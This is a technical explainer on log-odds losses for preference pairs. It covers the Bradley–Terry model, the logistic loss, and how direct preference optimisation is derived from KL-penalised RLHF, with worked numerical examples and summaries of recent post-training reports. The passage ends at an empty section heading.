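# Log-odds losses on preference pairs and how they relate to pairwise preference learning

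## Preference pairs, response probabilities and log-odds

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. Developers use large collections of these pairs late in training, once a language model can already write fluently, to make the better kind of response more probable. They do this by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the model ranks a pair the wrong way round. In most of these losses, an S-shaped curve called the logistic function converts a difference of log-probabilities, or of log-odds, into a probability that the judge prefers the recorded winner. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

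### What a preference pair contains

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, gives an example of a preference pair. The prompt, x, asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with the constraint "Start each sentence with the letter g." The winner, y_w, opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the constraint throughout. The loser, y_l, opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the constraint with its first word. Both came from the same model, GPT-4.5-Preview, which received the prompt once with the constraint and once without. The stored pair has to include the full prompt, because without the constraint both poems would be acceptable and there would be no visible reason to prefer either.

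A simple program could check that constraint, but most prompts allow no such check, so a person or another model has to compare the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected such comparisons from people. Two different models, out of a pool of 17, answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then independently rated each pair on a six-step scale, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better. The team kept the three verdicts that agreed most, discarded pairs on which even those three lay far apart, and averaged the three verdicts for each remaining pair. More than 6,400 annotators produced 40,476 samples. As Lambert notes, developers often reduce graded verdicts to a binary record before training, so "slightly better" counts for as much as "much better".

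Using a model to judge responses is cheaper. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for LLM-jp-4, a Japanese and English model family. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt from their own model, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser if the best score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. Judging models also make errors. Wang and colleagues report 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of known preferences, for GPT-4, the judge behind several older datasets, and note its bias towards its own writing.

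Whoever the judge is, a preference label only compares the two responses, so one is marked as the winner even if both are right or both are wrong. The preference probability η is the chance that the judge picks a given response when shown the same pair. We don't observe η directly, because the data contain only one or a few draws from it for each pair.

### How a model gives a response a probability

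A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt and on all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response of T tokens is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The product is usually tiny. Responses in the NVIDIA dataset average 1,695 characters, or around 420 tokens at roughly four characters per token. If the model assigned each token a probability of 0.8, which is high for open-ended prose, the whole response would have a probability of 0.8⁴²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹. Even a good response can have a probability this small, because the model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible texts, including every trivial rewording of that response. Programs therefore work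 with logarithms (natural logarithms throughout), which turn the product into a sum. In this example, the log-probability is about −93.7.

Because log-probabilities are summed over tokens, twenty more tokens at the same 0.8 make a response about 87 times less probable, whatever their quality. Some losses therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. In the example the average is −0.223 per token, and exponentiating it gives back 0.8, the length-normalised probability. Summing also gives every token equal weight. *GAW-PO* (2026) observes that standard DPO does this even for tokens in the losing response that had nothing to do with why it lost, and proposes token weights as a remedy. In the goldfish pair the fault shows at the first word, "In", but "glides" has the same weight in the sum.

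A model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over responses given a prompt, goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a policy to imitate example responses by raising the probability of their tokens. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually the policy as it stood after SFT, that serves as a fixed point of comparison. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

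KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. If only two responses were possible, and the reference policy gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the policy gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so the divergence depends on their order.

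### Two-stage RLHF

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point. RLHF starts with a policy that has been through SFT and has two stages. First, developers fit a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single score r(x, y), so that winners tend to score above losers. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a preference probability. Second, they train the policy to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is still accurate, and it helps prevent a collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate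 through the sampling of a response, so they use reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards those that scored well. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on the pairs.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that.

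| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Replacing a probability with its complement flips the sign of the log-odds, so 75% has log-odds of 1.10 and 25% has log-odds of −1.10. Log-odds change faster near certainty, and going from 90% to 99% is a bigger step in log-odds than going from 50% to 90%. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so adding 1.10 always triples them.

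The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds to probability. For example, σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1.10) ≈ 0.75. Log-odds can be any real number, and so can the difference between two scores or two log-probabilities. Applying σ to any such difference gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number is not necessarily the probability of any particular event.

### Three quantities that share a name

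In preference learning, "log-odds" has at least three meanings. In one example pair, the judge would pick the winner 75% of the time, and the policy gives the winner the log-probability of −93.7 worked out earlier and the loser −95.3.

The judge's log-odds of preferring the winner are log[η/(1 − η)], which is 1.10 here. They do not depend on the policy.

The policy's log-odds between the two responses are log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] = −93.7 + 95.3 = 1.6. The ratio inside the logarithm, about 5, is the pair odds. It is an odds in the strict sense if we assume the policy has written one of these two responses, in which case it wrote the winner with probability σ(1.6), or 83%. The ratio does not depend on how small the two probabilities are individually. The standard DPO code, which Lambert reproduces in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, computes the log-odds as the winner's log-probability minus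 the loser's. It subtracts the same difference for the reference policy and stores the result as "logits", another word for log-odds.

The last kind of log-odds compares the probability p that the policy generates a given response with the probability that it generates any other. When p is 2 × 10⁻⁴¹, 1 − p is indistinguishable from 1, so the log-odds equal the log-probability, −93.7, and add no information. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which *DDO-RM* (2026) lists among the modifications of DPO for its odds-ratio penalty, replaces p with the length-normalised probability. For the winner this is 0.8, which gives generation odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39.

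So one pair gives three log-odds, 1.10, 1.6 and 1.39, which need not be equal. The policy could even favour the losing response. A loss connects the judge's log-odds to the policy's by assumption. "The log-odds of the preferred response" could mean any of the three unless the reader knows which two things the odds compare.

### Where developers use these losses now

*WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of post-training, the work that follows a model's general training on text. Recent technical reports mostly fit that description. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, whose reasoning models are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The preference pairs needed no judge because, for 200,000 prompts, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the winner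 and one with 0.6 billion wrote the loser. Further SFT on the larger model's responses had made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between those responses and much weaker ones improved it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on Olmo 3's preference data at first left Instella-MoE less accurate than SFT had. DPO helped only after the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance the load among the model's specialised sub-networks.

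LLM-jp-4 used no reinforcement learning. Its final training stage was DPO, with 154,561 preference pairs for the smaller of its two models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* gives β = 0.5, applied to summed log-probabilities. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on over 100,000 pairs with β = 0.1.

Other developers generate new pairs during training, a variant called online DPO. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral had the current policy write two responses to each prompt, and a pairwise reward model estimated the probability that each was the better one. The loss weighted the responses by these probabilities instead of labelling one the winner, except that a response stuck in an endless loop was always labelled the loser.

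The Swiss Apertus 1.5 project used both offline and online DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so the team first ran offline DPO on a fixed set built from 245,898 judge-scored pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model went straight to online DPO. Average scores on the team's development benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger model and from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller. A side experiment compared the two methods on the smaller model, starting from SFT. Offline DPO left its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, almost unchanged (80.0 against 80.2), while online DPO raised it to 86.1, about level with reinforcement learning at 85.8. Offline DPO did gain three points on a multi-turn test, so the fixed pairs were weaker but still useful.

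The Apertus settings also show that a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing whether the loss averages or sums log-probabilities over tokens. The offline run used β = 25 with averaged log-probabilities, and the online run used β = 0.1 with summed ones. For two responses of 250 tokens each, these settings are equivalent, because 25 times the average equals 0.1 times the sum.

NVIDIA's recent models use RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) both describe reinforcement learning with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment. Both still compare responses in pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt, while *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares each response with a fixed one from another company's model.

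## How recorded choices become scores: the Bradley–Terry model and the logistic loss

Reward models and DPO both rely on the Bradley–Terry model to connect a judge's choices to scores. The model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability η that a judge prefers y to another response y′ then depends only on the two scores:

η(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

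In the odds, the denominators cancel, which leaves exp r(x, y) / exp r(x, y′), and the logarithm of that is a difference of scores:

log[η/(1 − η)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

If two responses score 2.1 and 1.0, the log-odds of the judge picking the first are 1.1, so the judge should pick it about 75% of the time. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 give the same prediction. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so any term that depends on the prompt alone cancels.

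The Bradley–Terry model can fit any preference probability between 0 and 1 when there are only two responses, but it can be wrong when there are three. Suppose judges prefer A to B with odds of 3 (75%) and B to C with odds of 2 (67%). Score differences add, so odds multiply, and the model requires the odds of A over C to be 6 (86%). I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the converse also holds. If odds multiply this way for every three responses, we can pick one response as a baseline and score every other by its log-odds against that baseline. The difference between any two scores is then the log-odds between those two responses, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

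### Chess players, handwriting and the choice axiom

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. *Introductory note to 1928*, by Glickman, describes the paper. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u and set the probability that player r beats player s at u_r/(u_r + u_s). Taking v = log u turns this into σ(v_r − v_s), the form above. He looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952. They used nearly the same algorithm and did not cite Zermelo. The Elo ratings that chess federations use are based on the same model.

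According to Glickman, Zermelo simply asserted the formula. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a reason for it, which he called the choice axiom. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent statement: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If people choose among A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, then without C they should choose A over B 75% of the time, because the odds stay at 3 to 1. Applied to pairs, the axiom gives the Bradley–Terry model.

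The axiom is doubtful when options are similar. If C is a light rewording of B, adding C should mostly take votes from B, which changes the odds between A and B. This problem doesn't arise when collecting preference pairs, because each pair offers only two options, but the example shows that the axiom is a substantive claim about how people choose.

### Gumbel noise and normal noise

Another justification starts from the inconsistency of judges. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered a person comparing two specimens of handwriting. How good each one seems varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever seems better at the time. Thurstone assumed these fluctuations were normally distributed. In his simplest case, the fluctuations are independent and have the same standard deviation, and the difference in quality, measured in those standard deviations,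 is 1.4142 times the normal deviate of the observed proportion of wins. If a specimen wins 75% of the time, the normal deviate is 0.674, so that specimen is 0.95 standard deviations better.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same account if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. Such noise falls below v with probability exp(−e^(−v)). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the derivation, which goes as follows for noise of scale 1. Let the true scores be r and r′, with a = exp r and b = exp r′.

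1. The perceived quality of y′ falls below t with probability exp(−b e^(−t)).
2. The perceived quality of y has density a e^(−t) exp(−a e^(−t)) at t.
3. The judge prefers y if its perceived quality is t and that of y′ is lower. Multiplying the two expressions gives a e^(−t) exp(−(a + b) e^(−t)).
4. This is a/(a + b) times the density of another Gumbel variable. Densities integrate to 1, so summing over all t leaves a/(a + b), the Bradley–Terry probability.

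The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal scale follows a logistic distribution. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) uses this property to model human choices. The difference between two independent normal variables is normal, so Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal curve in place of σ. In the table, the two models are scaled to agree at 75%, and the gap between the scores then widens.

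| Gap between scores, relative to the gap at 75% | Gumbel noise (Bradley–Terry) | Normal noise (Thurstone) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

Telling 90.0% from 91.1% at two standard errors would take nearly 3,000 comparisons of a single pair. Consistent with this, Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits. The models still differ in theory because normal noise violates Luce's axiom, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out. Hamilton and colleagues also attribute a psychological argument for Gumbel noise to Thompson and Singh (1967). An impression that averages many small stimuli is approximately normally distributed, while one set by the strongest stimulus typically follows a Gumbel distribution. I know of no evidence that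 people judge chatbot responses by the strongest stimulus, so convenience seems a better explanation for the choice of Gumbel noise.

The assumptions that judgments are independent and that judges can be pooled seem to me more questionable than the assumed shape of the noise. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood can rate both specimens higher, and that a fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. He accepted pooling many people's judgments provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements. Annotators who disagree about whether long answers are good are split in much this way.

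### The logistic loss as a negative log-likelihood

In practice the scores are unknown and a network has to estimate them from recorded choices. If the judgments are independent, the model's probability for the entire record is a product with one factor, σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), for each pair. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the product largest, as Zermelo did for chess. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the problem into minimising a loss. For one pair the loss is

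−log σ(margin) = log(1 + exp(−margin)), where margin = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

This is the logistic loss. It is 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) at a margin of 0, falls to 0.288 at a margin of 1.10, and rises to 1.386 at −1.10. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, note that people often train reward models with this loss without mentioning the Bradley–Terry model.

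The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −σ(−margin). Its magnitude is the probability that the model assigns to the option the judge rejected. This magnitude is about 148 times as large at a margin of −5 as at a margin of 5, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or gives nearly even odds.

### What the loss recovers from one pair

Suppose a judge compares the same two responses over and over and prefers y with probability η. Let m be the score of y minus the score of y′. When y wins the loss is −log σ(m), and when y′ wins it is −log σ(−m), so the average loss is

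L(m) = −η log σ(m) − (1 − η) log σ(−m)

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and that of log σ(−m) is −σ(m). Therefore

L′(m) = −η[1 − σ(m)] + (1 − η)σ(m) = σ(m) − η

The first derivative is zero only when σ(m) = η, that is, when m equals the judge's log-odds, log[η/(1 − η)]. The second derivative, σ(m)[1 − σ(m)], is positive everywhere, so this value of m uniquely minimises the logistic loss.

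Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* and credit it to earlier work on classification. Among all functions of a prompt and two responses, only the judge's log-odds (infinite when the judge's preference probability η is 0 or 1) minimise the expected logistic loss. This holds whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. The model adds the restriction that the function must be a difference between two scores.

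If a response wins 75 of 100 comparisons, the logistic loss is smallest at a margin of log(75/25) = 1.10. At that margin, each win contributes a gradient of size 0.25 that pushes the margin up, and each defeat contributes one of size 0.75 that pushes it down, so both sides total 18.75. The average loss is 0.562, compared with 0.693 at a margin of 0 and 0.799 at a margin of 3, where the model predicts a 95% win rate and the 25 defeats account for most of the loss. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.23, which gives a 95% interval for the win probability from roughly 66% to 82%.

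The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), behaves differently. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, list it as the loss of a method called SLiC. With 75 wins in 100, the average hinge loss for margins between −1 and 1 is

0.75(1 − m) + 0.25(1 + m) = 1 − 0.5m

This falls until m = 1. Beyond that point, the comparisons the response won add nothing and the ones it lost add more and more, so the minimum is at 1. It would still be at 1 if the response had won 51 times or 99 times. The hinge loss therefore recovers which response the judge prefers but not how strongly. The squared loss (1 − margin)², which Bareilles and colleagues list for a method called IPO, does keep the strength, but on another scale, with its minimum at 2η − 1, or 0.5 in this example.

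Predicting which response wins requires only the sign of the margin. Wills and colleagues show that a predictor has the highest possible accuracy whenever its sign is right on every pair where the judge has a preference. In the 75% example, margins of 0.01 and 5 both give 75% accuracy. The same paper also shows that a predictor's accuracy is below the maximum by at most √2 times the square root of its excess logistic loss. In the example, a predictor with the wrong sign loses 50 points of accuracy. Its excess loss is at least 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131, which gives a bound of 51 points, so the bound is nearly tight here.

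### What a fit recovers from a whole dataset

Preference datasets rarely contain a hundred judgments of one pair. They contain many prompts, typically with a single pair each, and a network has to fit all of them with one scoring function. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what such a fit recovers without assuming that true scores exist. They start from P(x, y, y′), the probability that a random entry in the data has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The preference probability follows from how often each of the two responses is the winner:

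η(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

The expected logistic loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences by this measure, so Pukdee and colleagues describe fitting as a KL projection. If the true preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, the divergence can reach zero, and the fit recovers them on every pair the data cover. Because the projection involves only preference probabilities, the scoring function does not have to learn how likely each response is to appear in the dataset.

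When the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, the fitted scores can depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time. Under the model, the first two rates would imply a rate of 90% for the third. If the data compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.76, 0 and −0.76, and the fitted probabilities are 68%, 68% and 82%. If the data compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted probabilities become 64%, 64% and 76%, even though the judges' preferences are unchanged.

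Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data with 16 responses. In one version, the preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, the researchers added cycles, making A more likely to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, while keeping each response's total wins, and therefore the best-fitting scores, unchanged. As the number of training examples rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both versions. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with them, because even the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model differed from the true preferences.

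### Scores as density ratios

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner comes from one distribution, p₊(y | x), and the loser comes independently from another, p₋(y | x). The score is then

r(x, y) = log[p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)]

up to a constant for each prompt. To see why, take three possible responses.

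| Response | Probability as winner, p₊ | Probability as loser, p₋ | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

An entry in which A beats B has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and one in which B beats A has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The odds that A beats B are therefore 0.18/0.06 = 3, which is A's ratio (0.6/0.2) divided by B's (0.3/0.3). For A against C, the odds are 0.30/0.02 = 15, which is again A's ratio divided by C's. This works for any pair because independence makes each entry's probability a product.

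On this reading, a score measures how much more typical a response is of the winners than of the losers. It measures quality only to the extent that the winners are better. If developers built a whole dataset like Lambert's goldfish pair, with the constraint only in the winner's prompt, a poem's ideal score would be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the constraint to its probability without it. For Olmo 3's pairs, it would be the response's log-probability under the larger model minus its log-probability under the smaller one. A clumsy sentence would get a positive score if the larger model wrote it more often than the smaller one. Pukdee and colleagues remark that the ratio resembles DPO's implicit reward, which compares the policy's probability of a response with the reference policy's.

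Independence between winner and loser is sufficient for preferences to fit the Bradley–Terry model, but not necessary. If preferences fit the model, some independent pair of distributions would produce them, even if the actual data came about in another way. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when someone writes the winner by editing the loser. Choosing the best and worst of four responses, as was done for LLM-jp-4, also breaks independence, because whether a response qualifies as the loser depends on the winner's score, but that alone does not show that the preferences fail to fit the model.

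### Margins and connectivity

With limited data, how well a fitted model ranks responses depends partly on the size of the true margins, according to Pukdee and colleagues. An estimated margin has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true margin. An error of 0.3 can reverse a pair with a true margin of 0.1 (a 52% preference) but not one with a margin of 2 (88%). In synthetic experiments, they spaced the scores evenly without changing the ranking, which widened the smallest margins. This improved accuracy substantially when data were scarce but helped less as data grew.

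The other is connectivity, which measures how far the training comparisons determine the scores of the test responses. For any two scoring functions the model could learn, we can compare how much they disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the worst case of this comparison over all such pairs of functions. It is zero if two functions can agree on every training pair and still rank the test responses differently.

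Suppose there are three responses, each with its own score, and the test weights them equally. If the data include comparisons of all three pairs equally often, connectivity is 3. If they include only comparisons of A with B and B with C, it is 1.5, since A and C are related only through B. If they include no comparisons with C, it is 0, because C could have any score. Zermelo encountered a similar problem in chess, where results cannot determine the relative strengths of two groups of players who have never played each other. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the mean squared error of the margins is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is twice as large when the comparisons of A with C are missing as when all three pairs are compared equally often.

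Most prompts in a preference dataset have one pair, so a separate score for each response would leave nearly all the pairs unconnected. Using one network to score every response connects them. Pukdee and colleagues measured this on real data by training a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama model. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested every version on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons, with fresh labels from a strong reward model.

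| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, which may explain why they provide little information about general instructions. SHP had the smallest margins but still did better than both, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. UltraFeedback did best with large margins and fairly high connectivity, though it also matched the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and four datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

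Making the losers very easy or very hard to beat also lowers connectivity. In the synthetic experiments, connectivity was 3.28 when losers were drawn uniformly, 0.03 when they came overwhelmingly from the lowest-scoring responses, and 0.006 when they came overwhelmingly from the highest-scoring ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high. Before training a reward model, developers can estimate connectivity from the data, but not the true margins, which depend on the scores they are trying to learn.

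## How direct preference optimisation is derived

The second stage of RLHF trains a policy to score highly while staying near the reference policy. Earlier researchers had already derived an exact formula for the best policy under any scoring function. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the scoring function for which a given policy would be best. Fitting that function to preference pairs with the logistic loss trains the policy itself, so the second stage is unnecessary.

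### The policy that maximises the score minus the penalty

For a given prompt x, the second stage looks for the policy with the largest value of

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

The first sum is the policy's average score and the second is its KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, their scores are 0, 0.693 and 1.386 (the logarithms of 1, 2 and 4), and β is 0.5. If the policy equals the reference policy, J = 0.277. Putting all the probability on C, the highest-scoring response, raises the average score to 1.386 but adds a penalty of 0.5 × log(1/0.04) = 1.609, so J falls to −0.223. The best policy lies between these two, and deriving it takes four steps of algebra.

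1. Both sums average over the policy's responses, so they combine into J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) {log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β}.
2. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the fraction. The part in braces becomes log{π(y | x)/[π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)]}.
3. This would make the sum a KL divergence if the new denominator were a probability distribution. Its values are positive, but they usually don't add up to 1. Their total is called the partition function, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).
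4. Dividing the denominator by Z(x) turns it into a distribution, and subtracting log Z(x) compensates for the division.

The result is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser. π* is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

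| Response | π_ref | Score r | exp(r/β) | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.693 | 4 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.04 | 1.386 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | | | Z = 2.56 | 1 |

The maximum is β log Z = 0.470. The policy that always writes C scores lower than this by β times its divergence from π*, or 0.5 × log 4 = 0.693, which gives the −0.223 found above.

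The algebra assumes that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. If π_ref were zero for some response, π* would also be zero for that response, whatever its score, so no preference for it could change its probability.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can equal π*. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning the policy can be any distribution over responses for each prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a class tabular, because it amounts to a table with a freely adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, so changing one probability usually changes others.

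### From the optimum to the loss

In principle, developers could now fit a reward model and compute π* directly. The obstacle is Z(x), which sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²¹⁰⁰ different responses of 420 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the score:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

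The unknown Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The next step assumes a Bradley–Terry judge, whose log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores. In that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

η(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β log[π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

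The judge's preference probability now depends only on two policies, one of which is known. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy they are training, π, and choose its parameters by maximum likelihood, as one would for a reward model. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

The DPO loss is the logistic loss with the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), as the score. Rearranging the logarithms gives a margin of β times a log-odds ratio, which is the logarithm of the policy's pair odds divided by the reference policy's pair odds. The loss's gradient pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, most strongly on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

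The example shows how minimising the loss can recover π* without the scores or Z. Suppose we know only that the judge prefers B to A and C to B, each with odds of 2. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is smallest when both margins equal log 2, or 0.693. Dividing by β gives 1.386, the logarithm of 4, so the policy's odds for each pair must be four times the reference policy's. That makes them 4 × 0.5 = 2 for B over A and 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 for C over B. The only probabilities with those ratios that add up to 1 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which is π*. Z is not needed because the policy's probabilities already add up to 1.

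Z(x) also cancels when a judge ranks several responses instead of two. In the Plackett–Luce model, the judge picks the best response with probability proportional to exp r, then picks the best of those remaining in the same way, and so on. Each choice is among responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels from its probability. Lambert notes that developers use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one.

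*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) places the DPO loss among older contrastive methods for fitting energy-based models. The paper treats the policy as the reference policy multiplied by a correction, exp(−energy), where the negative energy is the implicit reward divided by β. Fitting such a model normally requires an estimate of its partition function. Contrastive methods avoid this by training the model only to pick out the real data point from several candidates, and DPO does the same with two candidates.

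### Enough pairs, and an assumption the derivation does not need

Going from the formula to a trained policy also assumes enough comparison pairs, and real datasets are finite. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) proves that the fitted preferences equal the judge's everywhere if the data are infinite and cover every possible pair. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* points out that the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which reproduces the true score differences. The same problem arises when rating chess players who are not connected by any chain of games.

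*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the derivation also relies on an unstated assumption, that π* gives the winner a higher probability than the loser, and that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if this holds for every pair. The example contradicts this. The judge prefers C to B with odds of 2, but π* gives B twice the probability of C, because the reference policy favoured B eight to one and the penalty preserves part of that preference. The implicit rewards of C and B under π* are still 0.916 and 0.223, a difference of 0.693, and σ(0.693) is two-thirds, the judge's probability of preferring C. The substitution works on this pair as on any other, and both methods have π* as their optimum.

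Yang and colleagues are right that this optimum may not be what a developer wants. RLHF with a KL penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy will write the preferred response more often than the other, and DPO has the same problem because it targets the same policy.

### One implicit reward for each class of scores

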